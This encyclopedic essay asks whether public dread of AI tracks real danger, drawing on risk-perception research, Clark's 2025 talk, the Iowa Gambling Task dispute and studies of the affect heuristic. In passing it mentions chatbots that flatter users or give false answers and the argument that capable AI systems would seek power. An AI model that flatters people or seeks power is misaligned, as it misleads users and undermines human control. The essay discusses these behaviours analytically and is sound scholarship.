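# Public dread of AI and real risk: whether people sense technological danger before they can explain it

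## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Public dread of artificial intelligence is the widespread feeling that the technology may lead to something terrible and uncontrollable, often without a clear idea of what that would be. Psychologists have studied such feelings about nuclear power, pesticides and other hazards since the 1970s, largely to find out why the public and experts disagree about what is dangerous. Some people who build AI have now asked whether the public has sensed a real danger that it cannot yet explain.

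Jack Clark came to AI from journalism and co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to the podcast interview *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler). In October 2025 he spoke at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. "Generally, people know what's going on," he said in the talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He illustrated this with a nightmare that a schoolteacher related to his wife had described to him over Thanksgiving a few years before. In the dream, the teacher was stuck in traffic behind a car that would not move, honked, began to scream, and knew that the car in front was a robot car and that there was nothing to do about it.

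Clark therefore asked his colleagues to spend less time arguing over particular routes to disaster, such as cyberweapons or self-improving systems, and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also wanted anxious people to force the companies to publish data on whatever worried them, whether jobs, child safety or AI systems with the wrong goals. Neither proposal requires the public to be good at detecting danger. People have a claim to be heard about a technology that will change their work, even if they misjudge it. Clark offered no theory of how people perceive danger, and Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, remarked that Clark also came to no firm conclusion about the imminent danger.

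Still, the statement that people know what is going on is a factual claim, and one dream is weak evidence for it. A listener who already worries about losing control of AI will hear that worry in the story, while another could hear a complaint about driverless cars or traffic. Unless someone decides beforehand what would count against the claim, almost any nightmare will seem to confirm it.

### Three claims in one

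Clark's remark runs together three statements, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that people feel the danger before they can describe it. Many people have the feeling without a description. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026), a doctor and academic at the University of Melbourne, writes of a patient who had no clinical anxiety but a persistent unease about AI, and Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* reports a "vague but pervasive" unease in the public at large. Neither account shows whether the feeling came before any description of the danger. Blashki thinks that headlines often drive the anxiety, and a reader who has forgotten an article may still feel uneasy because of it, so a vague feeling can follow a description. Psychologists have the same problem with hazards in general. *On the relationship between personal experience,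 affect and risk perception* notes that much of the research assumes that feeling drives the judgement of risk and not the reverse. To check the order for AI, a researcher would want a record of what people felt before they had heard the arguments. Clark's advice would make that record harder to get, since he wants insiders to tell far more people what worries them and then ask those people how they feel.

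A separate question is whether the feeling carries information about the technology as well as about the person who has it. Clark began his talk by recalling that as a child he would see shapes in his dark bedroom and take them for creatures, then turn on the light and find a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he said, the light shows a real creature. But the child was afraid of the lampshade, and presumably would have been just as afraid of a creature, so knowing only that he was frightened would tell us something about children and the dark but nothing about what was in the room.

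The claim also requires proportion, meaning that the feeling is stronger where the risk is greater. This is a stricter requirement than information, because people's dread might respond to real features of a technology, such as whether its accidents kill many people at once, and still be a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

### Risk, affect and dread

"Risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among them an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), its probability, and its statistical expectation value. Regulators and engineers mostly want the last two. In the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

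expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose one machine kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand. The expected harm is ten deaths a year in both cases. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) point out that the technical concept of risk, which multiplies probability by severity, assumes society should be indifferent between two such machines, but that most people have a much wider idea of risk. They also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. The formula is also hard to apply to AI. The gravest outcome under discussion is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its severity is enormous and there are no past cases to count, so the dispute is mostly about the probability.

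Few people calculate when they react to a danger. In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) distinguish deliberate analysis of a hazard from the fast, intuitive response to it. They place affect at the centre of the intuitive response. Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad, which a person may have without being conscious of it. They illustrate it with how quickly a reader feels something at the word "treasure" or the word "hate".

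Researchers have measured dread by asking people about it. In 1978 and 1979, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had 175 people rate 90 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Gregory and Mendelsohn later used those ratings in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (1993). One question was whether people had learned to live with a risk and could think about it fairly calmly, or had great dread of it "on the level of a gut reaction". The wording is about what "people" dread, which is not quite the same as what the respondent dreads. Another question, on perceived risk, was about the risk of dying across American society as a whole.

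Gregory and Mendelsohn found that ratings of dread and perceived risk were not interchangeable, though researchers had often treated them that way. For 84 of the hazards, they estimated how strongly each rating was related to the raters' own guesses of yearly deaths, allowing for the other characteristics. On a standardised scale where zero means no relation, the figure was 0.38 for perceived risk and 0.08 for dread, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dread was associated mainly with threats to future generations, and it was lower for hazards that gave people pleasure.

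Their conclusion that expected deaths do not explain dread "at all" goes a little too far. When they collapsed the seven-point scales into three steps, the figure for dread rose to 0.23 and became significant, though still well below the 0.62 for perceived risk. The death figures were also people's guesses for an average year. A reactor that kills nobody in an average year and thousands in a very bad one would score close to zero. So the study suggests that people's dread is only weakly related to the deaths they expect, but it cannot establish that the same is true of actual danger.

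### Fear of something, anxiety about nothing in particular

The difference between fear and anxiety bears on the idea that people can feel a danger before they can explain it. For the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Ambiguity of Anxiety*, fear always has a concrete, definable object and anxiety does not. (His word *Angst* is also translated as "dread," as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Dread*.) Clinicians distinguish the two more by time. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance*, a review of five anxiety disorders, describes fear as an acute response to an immediate threat and anxiety as a diffuse unease about the future. On either account, much of the public feeling about AI is closer to anxiety.

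The theologian Paul Tillich argued in a lecture that people can turn anxiety into fear and then fight the object of the fear. Blashki gives his patients similar advice, "Name the worry", and finds that the unease usually becomes lighter once it is specific. This is sensible as medicine, but it complicates the evidence. Someone who names a worry may have discovered what the unease was about all along, or may have attached it to something in the news that week, so the later explanation does not prove what the feeling was about.

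The distinction is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The brain-imaging study *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* found that people waiting for a threat used overlapping brain circuits whether or not they knew when it would come. According to *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach*, there is little evidence that people use the word "anxiety" consistently, and many say "fear" or "worry" for the same state. A poll that counts people "worried" about AI therefore probably includes both kinds.

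### What it would mean for dread to track risk

"Dread tracks risk" can mean at least four things. A town below a dam will do for all of them.

| Sense | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right level | People are about as worried as the danger warrants | The dam has one chance in ten of bursting this year, and most of the town is badly frightened |
| Right ranking | People dread the more dangerous things more | The town fears the cracked dam more than the sound bridge |
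| Right timing | Dread rises before the harm | The town takes fright in the months before the dam bursts, not the week after |
| Right response to change | Dread moves when the danger moves | Fear falls when engineers repair the dam and rises when new cracks open |

The right level of dread is the easiest of these to reach by luck, because people who fear every technology will also fear the dangerous ones. Level is also hard to check, because nobody knows which answer on a seven-point scale of worry corresponds to a one per cent chance of disaster. High dread at a time of high danger therefore does not count as tracking here unless dread also differs between dangerous and safe technologies, or rises and falls with the danger.

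Testing whether people dread more dangerous technologies more requires many technologies whose harm is already known, so historical cases suit it better than AI alone. Testing whether dread comes before harm requires dated evidence from before the harm, but people who are always afraid would also pass, because they were afraid before every disaster. The hardest test is whether dread follows changes in danger, because it has to fall as well as rise. This would require asking the same survey question over several years and measuring the danger without relying on public opinion.

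Public dread can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, like the clothes on Clark's chair, is dread of a technology that did little of the harm people feared. A missed danger is a technology that did serious harm without much public dread beforehand. Counting false alarms is not enough to show that dread is worthless. In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, ten are dangerous, and people dread eight of those ten and 18 of the 90 safe ones. More than two thirds of the technologies they dread (18 of 26) are false alarms. Yet a technology they dread has a 31 per cent chance of being dangerous (8 in 26), against 10 per cent for a technology picked at random and under 3 per cent for one they don't dread (2 in 74). Dread in this example is wrong most of the time but still useful. If people had dreaded 80 per cent of the safe technologies too, their dread would not have helped identify the dangerous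 ones. The usefulness of dread depends on how much more often people dread dangerous technologies than safe ones, which a list of famous panics does not show.

Outcomes are an imperfect test of whether a fear was reasonable. A dam with a one-in-ten chance of bursting this year will probably hold, and the town's fear will then count as a false alarm even though it was reasonable. If the fear led the council to pay for repairs, it may even be the reason the dam held.

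### Why experts are the yardstick, and what is wrong with it

When a technology has a long record, researchers can compare public dread of it with the deaths or injuries it has caused. The worst things people fear from AI have no such record, so researchers usually use expert judgement instead. This is reasonable because specialists know how the systems work, have seen failures that the public has not, and can be surveyed for probability estimates rather than feelings.

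Experts also have feelings about the hazards in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The judged risks should have been uniformly low at that dose, but 95 of 97 respondents tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they felt worse about. The median correlation between rating and judged risk was −0.50.

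Slovic (2010), in *The Psychology of Risk*, stresses how much perceived risk depends on trust, so experts and the public may differ because of what they think of those in charge, even when they agree about the hazard itself. Experts on AI often work for the companies that sell it, as Clark does, which could bias them towards being too calm about the risks or overrating the technology's power. Agreement between the two groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the public may have picked up its worries from the experts. Expert surveys on AI are therefore useful for comparison, but they are a poor measure of the actual risk.

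### Four views of what dread tells us

Writers on risk have given four broad answers to the question of how public dread relates to real danger, and each may be right about some hazards and wrong about others. The first is that people sense a danger before they can explain it. The second is that dread misleads, because people respond to vivid images and repeated stories that have little to do with the expected harm. The third is that dread measures something experts leave out, such as who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it. Research following *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), which argued that regulators need to understand how people think about and respond to risk, has encouraged this view. The fourth is that people stay calm about a danger that specialists can already describe, and become afraid only after they have seen the damage.

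## The view that people feel a danger before they can explain it

Skilled people often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. In the early 1990s Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could pick out babies with a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. When the interviewers went through particular cases with them, the nurses recalled a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

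Clark's remark that people know what is going on with AI suggests that the public is in the same position as the nurses. The nurses made their judgement before they could explain it, and blood tests then confirmed it. Philosophers and neurologists have given several reasons to think that feelings, more generally, can be right before people can explain them.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands of strangers, but we usually cannot say which features we go by. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011), a survey of psychological research, adds the examples of riding a bicycle and speaking one's native language. Most native speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar, yet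 they follow them and are very good at spotting mistakes.

Polanyi also used an experiment closer to dread, in which Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of these with an electric shock. As Polanyi tells it, people soon reacted to the sight of the "shock syllables" as if they expected the shock, although they could not say which syllables these were.

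He thought the same ability helps scientists make discoveries. A scientist who chooses a good problem senses that there is something hidden to find, and this sense guides the search before anyone knows the answer. If that is right, a person could have a sound feeling about something nobody yet understands.

But the people in these examples had already learned a great deal. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects had received the shocks, and native speakers have heard an enormous number of sentences. A scientist has years of training in the field and, as Polanyi allowed, still chases many problems that lead nowhere. Polanyi shows that people can have knowledge they can't put into words, but not that they can have it without the experience that would normally produce it.

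### Fear as a way of finding out

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas addressed dangers that nobody has experienced. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argued that technology had extended what people can do far beyond what they can foresee, so people could not learn from tradition or past trials what to avoid. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", which meant using fear as a method of discovery.

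Jonas thought that we recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, because the bad forces itself on us. People seldom praise health until they have seen sickness, or peace until they have known war. We can therefore find out what we most want to keep by imagining different losses and noticing which ones frighten us. Someone who recoils from the thought of a future in which machines make every important decision has learned that they care about people governing themselves, and they may learn this before they have any theory of why it matters.

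This is a good account of how fear can teach us what we value, but not of how likely we are to lose it. A mother who imagines her child being hit by a car learns how much she loves the child, but nothing about the traffic on her street. Jonas wanted scientific forecasting to show what might happen, and fear to show what people would lose if it did. He also did not expect the right fear to arise by itself, because most of the people at risk are not yet born and the harm has no precedent. He therefore thought we have a duty to imagine the harm and then make ourselves feel an appropriate fear. By contrast, the schoolteacher's nightmare in Clark's talk was involuntary.

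Jonas also held that prophecies of doom should count for more than prophecies of bliss when the existence of humanity is at stake. His reason was that nobody has the right to gamble with the whole of humanity, even for a likely gain, so the rule would hold even if the prophets of doom were usually wrong. Jonas therefore gives a reason to be cautious and a reason to treat dread of AI as evidence of what people want to protect, but no reason to think that the dread matches the actual risk.

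### The body's alarm bell

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a way that feelings could carry information about danger. He and his colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain behind and above the eyes. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reports that these patients often had normal intelligence but repeatedly entered unsuitable business agreements and relationships and did not learn from the results. Their emotional reactions were also impaired, and Damasio concluded that good decisions depend partly on emotion.

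Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with sweat or a tight stomach, and the brain links that kind of choice to the reaction. When a similar option comes up later, the brain revives the reaction or a faint copy of it, and the person may turn away from the option before working out its consequences. Damasio compared this negative marker to an "alarm bell" and said it can sometimes operate without the person being conscious of it.

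On this theory, a feeling can reflect more of a person's past than the person can recall. In *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015), Verweij, Senior and colleagues similarly describe emotions as summing up an organism's experience with comparable situations. That would explain how the nurses could be right before they could say why. Whether it also applies to the public's feelings about AI depends on what experience those feelings sum up.

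### Four decks of cards

Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence say in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from one card game. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues disagree in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), naming their studies of brain-damaged patients as the main support. But the claim that a bodily warning comes before conscious knowledge does depend heavily on the game.

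In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player receives $2,000 in play money and tries to win as much as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player does not know this. Every card pays a fixed win, and some also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the following schedule for the first ten cards of each deck.

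| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look generous but cost the player $25 a card on average. Decks C and D pay out half as much but earn the player $25 a card.

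In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured how players' skin conductance changed during the game. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the fingers can pick up arousal that the player does not notice. The researchers were most interested in the five seconds before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about it.

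The Iowa team divided the game into stages. The "pre-hunch" stage began at about the tenth card, once players had taken some losses. The team reported that between then and about the fiftieth card, players began to sweat more before choosing from A or B and to prefer C and D, although they could not say which decks were good. In the "hunch" stage, which began at about card 50, players said that they liked some decks better or guessed that A and B were riskier, but could not explain why. At about card 80 most of them reached the "conceptual" stage and could explain what was wrong with the bad decks. About 30 per cent never reached this stage but still chose well. The patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat more before choosing and kept playing the bad decks, even when they could say which ones were bad.

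If all of this is correct, players got a physical warning at least 30 cards before they could explain it. This is about as close as laboratory research has come to demonstrating Clark's claim.

Even on this reading, the players in the Iowa experiment may have felt the danger before they could explain it, but only after they had lost money. A player who has drawn eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead and has no reason, conscious or bodily, to avoid it. The ninth card pays the usual $100 but takes away $1,250. People who dread an AI catastrophe, by contrast, dread something that has not yet happened.

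### What the players knew, and when they knew it

Critics have questioned the Iowa team's account of both when the bodily signal appeared and when players gained knowledge.

The evidence for an early bodily signal was weak from the start. In the 1997 data, players' average skin response was higher before choices from the bad decks, but the difference before the hunch stage was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) states that the difference between decks never reached significance at any stage. Players' early preference for the good decks was not significant either. In their 2005 defence, Bechara and colleagues repeated that the signals appeared early but reported no test of the difference.

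Tiago Maia and James McClelland, then at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the players had known more than they told the Iowa team. A player asked to tell "all you know" may forget to mention something or hold back a guess. For *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they therefore had 20 students answer the original questions and another 20 answer much more specific ones. The second group rated each deck from −10 to +10 and named the deck they would choose if they had to keep to one for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it took money away, and how much it took.

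Maia and McClelland reproduced the Iowa team's statistically significant results when they used the original questions. When they used the specific questions, most players showed usable knowledge when first asked, after 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always give information that justified the choice. Players reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because they were still trying out the other decks.

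To get the figure of 20 cards, Maia and McClelland counted an answer as correct if it matched the player's own results so far. A and B really are ahead early in the game, so a player could be correct at card 20 by knowing that B had paid well, which is hardly knowledge of the danger. Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore went back to their data to see when players realised that C and D were the good decks. By card 50, at least 80 per cent of players knew this on every measure. The Iowa team had placed the first hunches at about the same point, and found no significant bodily signal before it.

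Since Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, their players' bodies could still have reacted before the players knew anything. Fernie and Tunney repeated the experiment with electrodes. Their 32 participants, mostly postgraduates in Nottingham, played for real money. Half answered the Iowa team's open questions and half answered Maia and McClelland's specific ones. Most knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and their choices improved at about the same time. Fernie and Tunney found no difference between the good and bad decks in the skin response that preceded a choice, either before players reached that point or afterwards.

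The figure of 40 cards depends on the counting rule. In the group asked specific questions, players first gave the right kind of rating at about card 22 on average. If they also had to keep giving it at every later questioning, the average was card 39. Fernie and Tunney used the stricter rule for this group and the looser one for the group asked open questions, where the average was card 43. They did this because open questions miss a lot, but since the result depends on the rule, nobody can name the exact card at which a player "knew".

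The absence of a signal in 32 people does not prove that no signal exists. Skin conductance is a crude measure, and Fernie and Tunney did not record heart rate or breathing. One of their findings also partly favours Damasio. Before players showed knowledge, their skin reacted more strongly after losses on the bad decks, but only in those who later came to know which decks were bad. This could be the beginning of a somatic marker, or it could be a larger reaction to a larger loss, since the bad decks have by far the biggest penalties. Either way, the reaction came after players lost money, whereas the theory requires a warning before they choose.

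*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes a later experiment, a choice task in which the chances of winning shifted during play. Skin-conductance measurements from this experiment also did not support the hypothesis.

It is also unclear what the skin response means when it does appear. In the original game the bad decks have larger wins and losses than the good ones, so players might sweat before choosing them simply because more money is at stake. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and still preferred them. Bechara and the Damasios answered that the response might signal something good in this version and something bad in the original. That is possible, but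 players would then need some further feature of the signal to tell which it was, and Bechara and the Damasios had not identified one. Sweating by itself is evidence that a choice feels important, but people also sweat before events they welcome.

### What survives of the bodily warning

Bechara and colleagues reasonably asked their critics why patients who knew which decks were bad showed no bodily signal, if such knowledge causes the signal. Maia and McClelland had suggested in 2004 that the brain damage could have disconnected what patients know from both their skin responses and their behaviour. In their 2005 reply, Maia and McClelland argued that the damaged region probably produces bodily responses and guides behaviour by separate routes, and that a single injury often affects both. They also suggested that the patients played badly because the bad decks start out well, so players have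 to abandon an early preference, which people with this damage find difficult. Fellows and Farah tested this by reordering the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage. The patients then played about as well as anyone else. This is hard to explain if patients need somatic markers to choose well, although Bechara and colleagues maintain that abandoning a preference itself requires an emotional "stop" signal.

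In its 2005 defence, the Iowa team also described the hypothesis in a way that makes it less useful to Clark. Its central feature, they wrote, is that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person is conscious of them. It does not require people to make good decisions without conscious knowledge. They noted that patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than other people on certain tasks. Damasio could therefore be right that people need feelings to act on what they know, even if feelings seldom tell them anything new.

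A 2007 study by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, which Fernie and Tunney discuss, gives more support to the view that feeling comes first. Players bet on their own choices during the game. A player who knows that a choice is good should bet heavily on it, so betting measures awareness without requiring players to find the right words. Players who answered specific questions began to bet wisely earlier than players who answered open ones, but both groups began to choose the good decks at about the same time. This suggests that Maia and McClelland's questions partly create the awareness they are supposed to measure. It also suggests that becoming aware sooner does not make people choose better sooner, so something other than awareness may guide their choices.

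That something may not be emotion, and betting is an imperfect measure of what players know. Some may bet low because they dislike losing, even when they know they have probably chosen well. Turnbull and colleagues cite two other findings that agree with Persaud's. When the game runs about 25 times faster than usual, players have little time to reason but still learn in much the same way. Some patients with severe amnesia can also learn from the emotional results of their choices. These findings make it plausible that people can learn to prefer something without being able to recall why.

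Fernie and Tunney's results support a modest version of this view. Their players mostly knew which decks were worse but estimated the payoffs poorly, and by the end many still believed that the bad decks made money or that the good ones lost it. They could rank the decks without being able to explain the ranking. Turnbull and colleagues similarly interpret the early ratings as a gut feeling that players are conscious of and can report when asked. On this interpretation, the feeling comes after the first losses but before a good explanation.

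Chiu and colleagues then asked whether the players had learned as much as both sides assumed. They reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data by counting choices from each deck separately, where earlier analyses had combined A with B and C with D. Out of 100 cards, players took about 14 from deck A. They took 27 from deck B if they had answered the open questions and 22 if they had answered the specific ones. Both decks lose the same amount in the long run, but A's losses come every few cards, while B's are rare and large. Players learned to avoid the frequent losses much better than the rare ones. Chiu and colleagues report the same preference for deck B in 58 of 86 studies they had reviewed earlier.

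Chiu and colleagues conclude that players are short-sighted, and that neither hidden emotion nor conscious knowledge explains what they do. This goes too far, because players in both groups still took about 60 of their 100 cards from the good decks. Chiu and colleagues also believe that the specific questions steered people away from deck B, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly. The evidence for the contrast between decks A and B is much stronger, and that contrast matters more for AI than the dispute over timing. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI resemble deck B, with steady benefits and a small chance of an enormous loss. If people learn their feelings about a technology from its results, they should feel too calm about one of this kind until the loss happens. Public dread of AI is therefore unlikely to be a somatic marker of the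 sort Damasio described, and probably comes from something else, such as reasoning, stories or experience with other things.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgements are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views differed and found little disagreement. Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person has learned from earlier ones. From this they derived two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs people notice are reliably connected with what happens next, and people must have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice and quick,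 clear feedback.

The neonatal nurses met both conditions. Infection produces fairly regular signs, nurses see many babies, and blood tests soon show whether they were right. Chess masters meet the conditions too. An environment can be regular without being certain, so a good poker player can learn sound intuitions despite losing many hands. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do badly because the signs they rely on have little stable connection with the outcome. They may feel just as sure as the nurses, so Kahneman and Klein advised against using confidence as evidence that an intuition is sound.

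People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him good reason to trust his instinct. Someone who tests their unease about AI by asking whether other people feel it too has a milder form of this problem. The answers come quickly and often agree, but they contain no new information about AI.

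Whether the two conditions are met depends on the fear about AI. People who use a chatbot every day can discover that it gives false answers or flatters them, and may develop a good sense of when to check what it writes. That sense may go out of date, because companies often replace their models and each new model has somewhat different faults. There are no past cases of people losing control of AI altogether from which to learn the warning signs, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

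This applies to experts too. An AI researcher with a strong gut feeling about extinction has had no past cases from which to learn the warning signs. Researchers do have arguments and experiments that others can check, and their estimates deserve more weight than the public's to the extent that they rely on these. Their unexplained feelings about unprecedented events don't deserve extra weight. A feeling that fails the two conditions is poor evidence, but the danger could still be real.

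### Experience of powerful strangers

The best reply is that AI is less new to people than it seems. People have long experience of strangers who hold power over them and have unknown aims, even though nobody has lived alongside a machine more capable than any human. They have heard employers, governments and manufacturers promise that something was safe, and later learned that it was not. They know what it is like to lose control over a decision that affects them. On this view, the schoolteacher's nightmare about the robot car drew on knowledge of being powerless, and could be a sound judgement even if she knew nothing about how AI works.

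Some psychological evidence suggests that old experience can carry over in this way. Verweij and colleagues quote Damasio's view that the brain's machinery for choosing friends might also help with choices that have nothing to do with people, such as designing a house whose basement will not flood. Augusto describes experiments on artificial grammars, in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They learn something of the rules without being able to state them, and what they learn still helps somewhat when the experimenters change the letters but keep the rules. So people may recognise a familiar structure in unfamiliar material.

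But the same research shows that the transfer is usually incomplete, because knowledge that people cannot put into words stays partly tied to how things look and sound. Such knowledge also tends to be inflexible, and people's performance can collapse when experimenters alter the task. The reply therefore depends on whether AI shares the structure of the older experiences or merely reminds people of them.

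Turnbull and colleagues describe a three-deck variation on the Iowa game in which the experimenters attached emotional words to the decks before play began. Players did better when the good deck had pleasant words and the bad deck had unpleasant ones, and worse when the words were reversed. Misleading words also hindered the development of skin responses that distinguished one deck from another. Feelings from outside the game can thus help or hinder a player, who cannot tell which by examining the feeling.

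General anxiety seems to make people worse at spotting bad risks. In *Performance Under Stress*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2018) told some of their 76 students that they would be filmed and have to give a speech afterwards. Over 140 cards, the other students took an average of 58 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones. The students under stress took slightly more from the bad decks, and were slower to realise which decks were bad. This counts against the idea that anxious people are generally more alert to what will harm them. It does not show that worrying about a danger makes people worse at seeing that danger, because the speech had nothing to do with the cards.

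How well the reply works depends on whether people fear the companies or the machines. The people who run AI companies are literally powerful strangers, so no analogy is needed. Most adults have seen organisations play down a profitable risk, and sometimes the truth came out clearly enough for them to learn from it. A feeling that AI companies will not stop when stopping is expensive could therefore be at least partly trustworthy. It would still be biased, because people notice when organisations break promises but rarely think about the bridges and lifts that work every day.

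Experience with people is a less reliable guide to machines. A chatbot writes like a person, so its users apply what they know about people and may read warmth or sincerity into its answers. In humans, these signs have some connection to intentions. Nobody has established that the same is true of language models, and a friendly manner could wrongly reassure people as easily as a cold one could alarm them. The same problem affects the fear that AI systems will seize power. People have seen ambitious humans do this, but human ambition has a long evolutionary history that machines do not share. Some researchers argue that a capable system would seek power anyway, because power helps with almost any goal. The public's fear cannot show whether they are right. If they are, the analogy with humans holds for a reason most of the public has never heard. Otherwise, people are attributing a human motive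 to a machine.

Even a sound intuition about powerful strangers might not match the actual risk. Strangers with money and influence also gave the public vaccines and pasteurised milk, and anyone who distrusted all such products would have been wrong about those. This distrust would be informative about technologies only if it were stronger where the people in charge have more power and fewer checks on them. It may well be, since most people can tell a regulated dairy from a company that answers to nobody. Their dread would then be useful evidence about whether anyone would prevent a disaster, but not about whether the technology could cause one.

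## The view that dread misleads

People's dread of AI mostly doesn't come from past AI disasters, and several psychologists and legal scholars think the usual sources of dread are poor guides to danger. They argue that how dangerous a technology seems depends largely on whether people like it, how vivid its worst outcome is and how often they hear warnings about it, so a technology that will do little harm can still frighten people badly.

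### One feeling behind two answers

Among the technologies that a society keeps, large risks should tend to go with large benefits. People accept the dangers of surgery and cars because both are so useful, but regulators would soon ban a dangerous drug that did nobody any good. However, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is.

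Their explanation is the affect heuristic, which means judging how risky or useful something is by how one feels about it. Suppose a pollster asks a woman how risky nuclear power is. She doesn't know the accident statistics, but the words bring to mind images, perhaps a mushroom cloud or a cooling tower, and each image feels slightly good or bad to her. Her overall feeling is bad, so she answers that the risk is high. When the pollster asks about the benefits, she relies on the same feeling and answers that they are low.

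If feeling is the quick way to an answer, people in a hurry should rely on it more. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and bicycles. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer began to beep. The average student's risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. These figures leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme. The gap was wider when the researchers compared students with each other on each item. The average correlation was then −0.37 for the hurried students and only −0.12 for the others, who came fairly close to judging risk and benefit separately. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and slightly positive without it.

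In another experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits.

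A general feeling influences people's judgements but does not determine them, and the results varied a lot around the averages. The passages shifted the rating they were meant to shift only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the following average changes, again on a ten-point scale.

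| What people read | Change in the rating they had read nothing about |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

Three of these results fit the theory, but one does not. Under the theory, people who read about low benefits should have liked the technology less and rated it as riskier, and they did not. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may understand that a fairly useless technology is unlikely to also be very dangerous, which would be good reasoning.

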